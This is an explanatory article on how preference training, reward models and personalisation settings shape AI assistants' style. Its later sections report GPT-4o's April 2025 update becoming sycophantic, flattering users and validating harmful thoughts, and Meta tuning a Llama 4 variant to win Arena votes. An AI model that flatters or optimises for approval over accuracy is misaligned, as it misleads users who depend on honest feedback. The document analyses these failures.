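# Whether AI personalisation reflects user preferences or developer-set ones

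## Whose preferences a personalised answer can follow

Personalisation is any change in an AI assistant's answers that depends on who the user is or what that user has set. The developers of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer several tools for this, including personality menus, style settings, a box for standing instructions and a memory of earlier conversations. But an assistant also has a default style, which is how it writes when the user has set nothing, and that style comes from training done before the user arrived. A personalised answer therefore reflects both the training and the user, and it is often hard to tell how much comes from the user.

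Suppose two people send an assistant the same message, saying that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One has set the assistant to be blunt, the other to be warm. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, prints two answers that fit this case. The blunt answer is that the user will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm answer opens with sympathy, followed by advice to do one quick run-through, choose one or two points for the audience to remember, and rest.

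The users' settings can explain the difference in tone, but much else is the same. Both answers go straight to advice without asking what the talk is about, and both recommend rehearsal and rest. Neither user asked for any of this. The users also didn't decide what "blunt" would mean, which could have been a scolding or a three-word reply. Tracing such features to their origin requires some knowledge of how an assistant acquires a style.

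### Text prediction, preference training and the reward model

In the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous quantity of writing which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. A model with only this training tends to continue from a question rather than answer it. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar of 2009, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, produced two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

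In one part of that further training, developers show the model examples of requests with good responses, from which it learns the form of a reply. In another, called preference training, people and now sometimes other AI models compare answers, and the model learns from their judgements of which is better. Lambert says that models learn style mostly in preference training. Learning from examples adjusts the model one fragment of text at a time, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also marks some of them as worse.

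Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model to stand in for them. This is the reward model. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The standard way of fitting it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

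P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and a rater should pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. Training fits the reward model's gaps to the raters' choices by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the answer the rater chose. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

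The score depends only on the request and the answer, because the formula has no term for the rater. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines a pool in which 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. Under Bradley-Terry, that split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41 in favour of directness. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked the direct answer six times in ten, although a personalised assistant ought to treat the two cases quite differently. Because training pushes towards the higher score, the 40% mostly get direct answers like everyone else, rather than getting caveats 40% of the time. How often they get direct answers depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the score.

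Gârbacea also claims that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish unanimous raters from evenly split ones. This is too strong as a claim about the formula, because unanimity widens the gap between two answers' scores and an even split closes it. The claim better describes the data that developers collect. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, so the labels for those comparisons could not show disagreement.

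After training, a system prompt can also shape the model's answers. This is text placed before the conversation to instruct the model on how to behave, and users often do not see it. It changes the model's input without changing the model itself. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4, for example, contained wording against sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

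### The routes of personalisation

In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Sampson and Bogen (2025) classify the technical ways a system adapts to a person. The simplest is to use the request itself, so a user who mentions living in Wicker Park, Chicago, gets suggestions for restaurants nearby. Most of the others add information that the user did not type this time.

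Settings are the most rigid form of personalisation. They hold details such as language, location, age or preferred tone, which the system either attaches to the request or uses to filter the output. When the setting is a personality menu, the user only chooses among personalities the developer has defined. Custom instructions give the user more freedom because they are free text, which the user saves and the system adds to every conversation. However, the model also receives a system prompt that someone else wrote.

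Memory consists of facts and preferences that the system keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. The user may tell the system what to keep, or the system may choose without asking. Sampson and Bogen describe a related technique, user modelling, in which other AI models compress a person's behaviour into a profile, sometimes just a long string of numbers. They warn that it is hard to tell which characteristics a profile captures, and even harder to give users control over it. An answer that draws on such a profile may follow a guess about the user that the user has never seen.

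Training on one person's ratings changes the model, or a small part of it, whereas the other routes change its input. As of 2025, Sampson and Bogen thought this conceivable for individuals but found that developers mostly used such training for groups of users or specialist fields. *PRISM-X* (2026) tested it on individuals. People who had taken part in PRISM, a 2023 collection of preferences, returned to compare four models: one without personalisation, one trained on everybody's ratings, one with weights fitted to their own ratings, and one personalised through its prompt.

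The method of personalisation may limit how far an answer can reflect the person's preferences. Gârbacea argues that prompts can guide surface behaviour but do not easily reshape the reasoning patterns underneath. If so, settings, custom instructions and memory would leave much of the default style in place. She describes this as a general limitation but does not measure it, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

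### The developer, the pool of raters and the individual

Developers influence style partly on purpose, such as by writing a system prompt or designing a persona. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, distinguishes this from personalisation in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*. It uses "personality" for the system's character or voice and "personalization" for adaptation to the individual, and notes that a chatbot can have a personality without any personalisation. So a product with a lively character may feel personal even if it treats all its users alike.

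Other influences are accidental. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed relevant factors. The OpenAI researchers suspected that their instructions to the raters were the cause. They had told the raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest acknowledgement of uncertainty, so the raters may have rewarded hedging and the reward model may have learned the pattern. Though presumably unintended, the hedging is still a developer-set preference, which is any leaning that comes from the developer's rules, data or rewards, whether or not anyone intended it. Lambert mentions a bias towards length as another hazard of this kind of training.

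The developer's preferences are hard to separate from the raters'. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper lists several groups whose preferences shaped the model. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, rated the answers and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so the contractors' preferences were partly what their employer had asked them to prefer. OpenAI's customers supplied the requests used as training data, and their interests could differ from those of their own end users. Applications now also gather comparisons from ordinary users, who aren't given labelling instructions, but the developer still decides which answers to compare and how to use the votes.

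*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computed separate rankings of language models for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different models, and compared each with a ranking pooled across users. With Bradley-Terry coefficients, the correlation between a user's own ranking and the pooled one averaged only 0.04, and for 57% of users it was near zero or negative. With Elo ratings, another way of scoring the same votes, it averaged 0.43. The two results should be closer if the individual rankings were stable, so the very low figure is probably partly noise. Even at 0.43, however, the pooled ranking would be a poor guide to what a given user likes.

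The user contributes the request, the settings, the instructions, the remembered facts and sometimes the ratings. In the answers to the panicking speakers, the users chose between bluntness and warmth, the developer determined what those words would produce, and the shared tendency to give immediate advice probably came from training. Reading the answers cannot confirm where a feature came from. A sympathetic opening might come from a user's setting, from raters who liked sympathy or from a line in a system prompt. Separating these sources requires a comparison that varies one while holding the others fixed.

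### Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences

The part of an answer that follows the individual can follow their stated, revealed or endorsed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want in a survey, setting or instruction. A revealed preference is what their ratings or choices show they favour. An endorsed preference is what they would still want after reflecting on it and knowing how they came to want it.

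A user's stated, revealed and endorsed preferences can easily differ. Suppose a writer's custom instructions ask for frank criticism of her drafts, but over the following month she gives a thumbs-up to replies that praise her and abandons the conversations that don't. Her stated preference is for criticism, while her revealed preference is for praise. An assistant that follows the instruction will become harsher and one that learns from her ratings will become kinder, yet the developer of either could truthfully call it personalised. Her endorsed preference is still unsettled. If she saw the record, she might conclude that she had been rewarding flattery in weak moments. She might equally decide that she never really meant the instruction and that encouragement keeps her writing.

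In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel distinguishes between several possible aims for AI systems, including following a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences or informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if rational and informed. He argues that behaviour is an unreliable guide, partly because many different sets of goals are consistent with the same observed choices. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking a link, which may not benefit the person who clicks or reflect their values.

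Informed preferences have a drawback too, as Gabriel acknowledges, because someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually display. If the developer applies it, its judgement of what users would want on reflection becomes another developer-set preference that is unusually hard to challenge. Asking the writer herself, with her ratings in front of her, leaves the judgement with her. It also fits the account in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), in which people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On that account, a thumbs-up is evidence of what she values, to be weighed against other evidence, and is a poor thing to optimise for in itself.

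### Four questions about a choice

Whether a personalisation feature gives its user a genuine choice depends on four questions:

1. Does the output change with the person?
2. Does it change in the direction that person wants?
3. Who fixed the options and the default?
4. Can the user see the effect and reverse it?

A restaurant menu does well on most of these. Diners who order different dishes each get what they ordered, and they can see what is on the plate and order something else next time. The kitchen limits them to the dishes on the list, but they still make a real choice. By the same reasoning, a developer who writes every entry in a personality menu limits the user's choice without making it unreal. The comparison fails for the default, because a diner who orders nothing gets nothing, while a user who never opens the settings still gets a style the developer picked.

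A pedestrian-crossing button that is wired to nothing can still satisfy the people who press it, because the light eventually turns green and some of them believe they caused it. Satisfaction alone therefore cannot establish that a feature works; one has to know what would have happened without it. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (2026) included this kind of comparison. For five days, 992 people sought advice from language models, some personalised from past conversations or a survey and some not personalised. Several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure, and without the non-personalised group they could easily have been credited to personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

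Personalisation can also change an answer in a way the user does not want. An assistant might infer from someone's job that they need simple explanations, and irritate an amateur expert with every reply. A test that checks only whether two users get different answers would miss this error. A person-swap test can catch it by comparing how a user rates answers made for them with how they rate answers made for someone else. Whether the user can then reverse the error depends on how the assistant stores its inference. It is easy to delete a wrong entry from a readable list of memories, but hard to correct a profile stored as a string of numbers.

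### When the system has shaped the want

All of this takes the person's wants as given, but an assistant that someone uses every day may help form the wants it then satisfies. The philosopher Jon Elster examined the general problem in *Sour grapes* (2016; first published in 1983), starting from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and declares them too green. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice and social choice when a process that "preempts the choice" may have shaped those wants. He uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people have adjusted in this way to what is available. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied desires would find that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, even though the fox thinks so because he was convinced that he could not have them.

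According to the preface to the reissue of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, if preferences adapt without limit, people will be satisfied with whatever anyone does, so their satisfaction gives no guidance on what to do. This matters for an assistant's default style. Users who have only ever had long, cheerful answers may come to find anything else curt. A developer who then surveys them will find that they like long, cheerful answers, but if their tastes are adaptable enough, they would have liked terse answers just as much had those been the default. How adaptable tastes in style are is an empirical question. *Tailored to you* reports effects of exposure on people's perceptions of AI and behaviour towards it, which is suggestive but does not show how far their tastes in style adapt.

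In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires, which he called second-order. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to be free of wanting it. The writer who rewards praise could be in a milder version of this position if she wishes praise pleased her less. An assistant that learns from her ratings would then serve a desire she would rather not have.

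Frankfurt's distinction concerns whether a person's desires fit together, so it would not help the fox, whose desires already do. A system that shapes what people want could in principle also shape what they want to want. Elster's concern is where the desire came from. An endorsed preference has to survive both reflection and the discovery of how it arose. Some adapted tastes will. A user may find out that they like short answers only because an assistant kept giving them, and still decide to keep them. For that decision to mean much, the user needs some experience of the alternative, so a setting that makes it easy to try another style for a few weeks and then switch back is more valuable than its modest effect on any single answer would suggest.

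## How training on pooled ratings produces a default style

An assistant's default style can be far more uniform than the tastes of the people who rated its answers. When raters slightly favour a surface feature, such as brevity or bulleted lists, the reward model learns to give answers with that feature higher scores. Training the assistant for high scores then spreads the feature to nearly every answer, even if no developer intended it.

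### From a 60/40 split to near uniformity

Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and nothing else separates the two. As with the earlier split over direct answers, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. When developers train the assistant on such rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that this training aims at:

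P_tuned(answer) = P_start(answer) × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for a short answer by the formula for a long one removes Z:

odds of short after training = odds of short before training × exp(β × reward gap)

If the starting model wrote short and long answers equally often, the odds of a short answer before training are 1. A penalty of strength 0.1 makes β equal to 10, so the odds after training are exp(10 × 0.405), or 1.5 to the power 10, which is about 58. The assistant then gives short answers about 98% of the time.

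The table below repeats the calculation for closer votes and stronger penalties, with answers evenly split before training. Each cell shows the share of short answers after training.

| Raters who prefer short answers | Penalty strength 1 | Penalty strength 0.5 | Penalty strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At a penalty strength of 1, the assistant happens to reproduce the raters' 60/40 split, and any weaker penalty exaggerates it. This is because the training objective doesn't reward matching the split. Every short answer scores 0.405 higher than a long one, so replacing any remaining long answer with a short one raises the total score, and only the penalty limits this. Training uses the share of raters who preferred short answers as a measure of how much better short answers are.

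Christian and colleagues describe real training as approximating the formula, so a developer who stops early will get a weaker effect. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. The result depends heavily on the starting model too. If that model wrote short answers only 1% of the time, the same vote and penalty would raise the rate to about 37%. If the raters were evenly split, the reward gap would be zero and the starting model's rate of short answers would not change.

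### The features that win votes

Votes on Chatbot Arena are good evidence of what raters prefer. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, examined how far those votes depend on length and layout. LMSYS ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which ordinarily gives each model a single strength score. For this analysis, it added variables for the differences between the two answers being compared in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so that 20 extra words count for more between short answers than between long ones, and then normalised the result.

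In LMSYS's analysis of votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

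The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus rose to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for formatting and to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, so it had probably lost more votes because of its plain layout than because of its brevity. The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first throughout.

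These results are observational, and LMSYS warned that longer answers may also have more substance. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step gives an answer that is both longer and more likely to be right. The figure of 0.249 may therefore overstate how much raters like length itself. Still, if length added no substance and a reward model learned a gap of that size, a model that started out giving long and short answers equally often would, after training with a penalty of 0.1, give long ones about 92% of the time.

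Tone seems to matter less. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by LMArena (now Arena) in April 2025, used a language model to label the tone of each answer and added those labels and an emoji count to the regression. Very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, slightly negative tone −0.043 and emoji count −0.004, compared with 0.238 for length. In raw match-ups, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Arena suggests that neutral answers may come across as disengaged. But the raw figure also includes any advantage the very positive answers had in length, layout and quality, so the coefficients are a better guide to the effect of tone.

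Some raters outside Arena also favour length and formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found strong preferences for both on a rival leaderboard, which interrupts people's ordinary chats to ask them to compare responses.

Researchers in these analyses chose in advance which features to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead derived the features from seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complicated differences into a few recognisable components, on the differences between paired answers. They then used a language model to describe each component in words, and a regression to estimate how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness could outweigh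 the other features.

Movva and colleagues found that, in Arena's votes, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. This looks much larger than LMSYS's coefficients for formatting, but Movva and colleagues controlled only for length, while LMSYS's regression also accounts for each model's strength. Some of the 19 points may therefore reflect the strength of models that also format heavily.

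Across the datasets, raters consistently liked direct, on-topic answers and preferred structured formatting to prose. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover a wide range of values, directness added 36 points to a response's chance of being chosen, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points reduced it by 48.

Most other preferences, including the preference for confidence, varied between datasets. In HH-RLHF, a set of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit, but answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 in PRISM. Flippant jokes did well on Reddit and Arena and badly in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly train on several of these datasets at once, so whether their assistant ends up confident or hedging, playful or earnest, may depend on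 the proportions in which they mix them. The assistant's style would then partly reflect the developers' choices as well as the preferences of thousands of raters.

### What the reward model learns from the votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns such preferences. The strongest preference in the Arena data was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Many of these refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. They trained a reward model on the votes and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers quite reliably.

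They then swapped the winning and losing labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest. The retrained reward model scored 46.2% on safety, and its other scores did not measurably change. This is some evidence that reward models learn what the votes contain, but the experiment covers only one small model and one preference.

The relabelling also shows how much influence a developer has over pooled ratings. The voters had expressed a clear preference, and the researchers reversed its effect by editing a small part of the data. They had good reason to, but a developer could alter a preference about tone or length in the same way.

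A reward model can also learn a preference the raters never had. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The raters were probably penalising digressions, but a reward model trained on their choices might score answers lower for mentioning sustainability even when the user wants to hear about it.

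### A model tuned for votes

In April 2025, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed what can happen when a developer optimises for this kind of approval. Meta had entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the Arena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but users noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference".

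Meta said in its defence that it had been testing a chat-optimised version among others. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. LMArena later scored the public version, and AiNews reported that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outperformed it.

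The two versions of Maverick are useful to compare because they share a model family but differ in tuning. The experimental version dropped in the ranking once LMArena controlled for style and tone, so these had evidently won it some of its votes. The emoji may have contributed little, since their coefficient was negligible, and could simply have accompanied the length and formatting that voters rewarded.

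Developers have an incentive to tune this way. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by Chatbot Arena scores. Style control reduces the incentive by correcting the published ranking, but it does not change an assistant already trained on the uncorrected votes.

Arena has continued to find biases of this sort. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 records two in votes cast partway through a conversation. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The second bias may exist because people had grown used to that company's style, or because its models continue one another's conversations better.

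### What comes from the base model

A reward model's leanings come from the language model it is built on as well as from the raters. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on ratings, so it starts with whatever that model learned from its original text. Christian and colleagues looked for traces of this in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score single words as answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

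Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based model.

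Different developers had trained these models on different data, which might have explained the gap. So Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, with one model in each pair built on Llama and the other on Gemma, using identical ratings and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through. In their experiments, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A pair that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap, though the training method may have helped preserve it.

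The base model therefore affects the assistant twice. It supplies the starting probabilities in the formula above, and it can also shift the rewards through the reward model. How much this matters for style is less certain. One-word answers provide little evidence about length or layout, and Christian and colleagues think that preference training deals effectively with style and tone, unlike deeper values.

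Some habits of expression, however, seem to come from the text a model is first trained on. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to imitate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. They give the example of Claude referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. They also know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly encourage its expressions of emotion. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is. If it is right, a warm or emotional manner may come partly from human writing in general, as well as from raters who liked warmth.

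### Who the raters are and what they can choose

OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors followed their employer's written instructions. Other groups of raters work under different conditions. Arena's voters are volunteers, whom Willison describes as a large community of model enthusiasts. Reddit's users vote on one another's comments with no thought of training an assistant. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Those participants favoured neutral language but disliked answers that declined to express any view. They might have favoured neutrality less if the organisers had asked them to discuss recipes.

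Gârbacea argues that English-speaking, Western and educated people dominate the current datasets. She cites earlier research in which the opinions language models expressed had correlations up to 0.3 higher with the views of liberal, educated Westerners than with those of other groups. That research covers opinions on public questions, so it does not by itself show that the same groups' tastes in length or tone prevail.

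Raters can only choose among the answers they see, so the developer's method of generating answers limits which preferences they can express. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment used a single model to write four answers expressing diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond, and Community Alignment's in their content. Someone in PRISM who wanted an answer based on more traditional values may never have been shown one.

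Some of the raters are now language models. *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented in 2025, found no correlation between their judgements and more concrete measures of alignment. Developers also have their own aims. Marks and colleagues describe Anthropic as adjusting its model so that the responses "better align with our preferences", where "our" refers to the company. They give helpfulness, accuracy and thoughtfulness as examples. Most users would presumably endorse these, but the company decides what counts as thoughtful.

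### The loss of variety

Training can also reduce variety. In the 60/40 example, two answers to the same request would differ in length half the time before training and about 3% of the time afterwards.

Variety would shrink further if raters favoured familiar wording, a tendency known as typicality bias. Suppose a model has six ways to open a story and uses one of them half the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose also that the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of an opening's starting probability. With a penalty of 0.1, the formula then squares each starting probability before rescaling, and the most common opening rises from 50% to 83%, even if the raters have no preference about the story itself. The rate of 0.1 is invented, and experiments would have to measure the real one, but a slight bias would be enough to make an assistant repetitive.

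The effects may reach people's own writing. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She takes this as a sign that training on pooled ratings suppresses diverse viewpoints. PRISM's participants did reward neutral language, so pooled ratings could plausibly have contributed to the increase. But a cautious system prompt or a developer's policy on controversial topics could have the same effect. Separating these explanations would require comparing assistants that differ only in how their developers combined the ratings.

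### Does the average user exist?

Gârbacea's broader objection is that pooling optimises for an "average user" who may not exist. She pictures users' preferences as clusters, with the pooled reward in the empty space between them. She also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, but uses it to motivate her claim that any way of combining preferences involves a choice of values.

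A default style that compromises between users' preferences may suit few of them, but this applies to some features more than others. If some users want a sentence and others want an essay, a medium-length answer could disappoint both groups. When the choice is between lists and paragraphs, strong optimisation gives nearly everyone the format that most users prefer, which serves the majority well.

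The objection becomes stronger with several features. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of five unrelated features, an assistant that followed the majority on all five would match the full preferences of only about 8% of users, even though most would like any given feature. Real tastes are probably correlated, which would raise the figure.

Still, people seem to agree about a good deal. Raters preferred direct, on-topic answers across datasets, even though they disagreed about jokes and confidence, and an assistant that served only this shared preference would already be useful to most people. Gârbacea considers the argument that pooled training is good enough because most users are satisfied. She replies that they cannot know what they are missing because they have never tried a personalised alternative, which is fair but does not show that they are missing much.

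In Movva and colleagues' analysis of the Community Alignment dataset, the choice between paragraphs and lists divided raters far more than any other feature. Its effect varied between individuals with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, although the pooled data strongly favour lists. Fitting this feature to each person improved predictions of their choices only slightly on average, but that average may hide a larger benefit to the 18%.

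This evidence supports making directness and relevance the default for everyone and letting each user choose the format. Gârbacea similarly proposes personalising style, tone, length and format while keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Her claim that pooled training fully satisfies no one is harder to defend, since many people who like lists are getting lists. People who prefer paragraphs have the most reason to complain, and they need a setting strong enough to override the assistant's trained tendency to write lists.

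## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the model's later withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, with training that drew partly on those users' ratings. The update followed users' approval too closely, and the model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began removing the update three days after the rollout finished. That August, OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users after protests, and retired it in February 2026. Many users knew in August that they wanted GPT-4o's manner, but OpenAI decided whether they could have it.

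### How users' ratings entered the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. OpenAI chooses the signals and their relative weights.

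The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably increased the sycophancy further, because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

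A modest change in the weights of the training signals can have a large effect on how often a model flatters. As an invented example, suppose that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. Suppose also that the penalty strength is 0.1 and the starting model flatters half the time. By the formula for tuned models given earlier, training on the primary signal alone leaves about 5% of answers flattering. Giving the thumbs signal 30% of the weight raises this to 35%, and giving it half the weight raises it to 73%.

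Personalisation seems to have played a smaller part. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the update as an adjustment to the model's "default personality". ChatGPT was giving much the same praise to everyone, even though praise for one's own idea feels personal.

OpenAI gave users little warning. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" but not the new reward. OpenAI later admitted that it should have explained more, though it may not always have been able to. When it released another GPT-4o update in August 2024, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet describe exactly how the responses differed. A developer that selects models by user approval can therefore release a change in manner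 before anyone understands it.

### Why OpenAI released the update

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and has experienced staff talk to the model. It also runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the test users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release check for it.

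OpenAI had to weigh users' approval, as measured in an A/B test, against the unease of a few employees. It gave more weight to the test results, and later called this "the wrong call". The test was a particularly weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to optimise.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about personality block a launch even when A/B results looked good. These changes give more weight to the developer's judgement and less to users' clicks, though many users had reached the same judgement about this update.

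### How approval adds up to flattery

OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up rates one answer, but the value of praise depends on how the assistant treats other work. Suppose half the business plans people share are good. If an assistant praises 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, a plan it praises has an 80% chance of being good. If it praises 95% of both, that chance is 50%, the same as for any plan, so the praise carries no information. Yet the second assistant praises more plans, and each user it praises may reasonably click thumbs-up.

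*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study of user discussions, describes people who no longer knew which responses to believe because ChatGPT would validate any position. Some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. About 9% of the discussions raised serious concerns, including that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts. Other users valued the validation, and many used ChatGPT as an accessible source of therapeutic support.

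People easily recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32). But a thumbs button records a general reaction, which may combine relief, pleasure and usefulness, rather than a judgement about whether the assistant is flattering the user.

Another possible explanation is that the users who clicked thumbs-up and the users who complained may have been different people. OpenAI did not say in its two posts how far the groups overlapped. If the overlap was small, the update failed mainly because it gave people with conflicting tastes the same conversational style. If it was large, many people had rewarded something they would not endorse on reflection. OpenAI's remedies addressed both possibilities. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer a choice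 of several default personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that this was the biggest complaint in a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI staff. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the launch also added four personalities for users to choose from, one of them warm and laid-back. Many users still asked for GPT-4o by name, so a warm personality on a different model was evidently not what they wanted.

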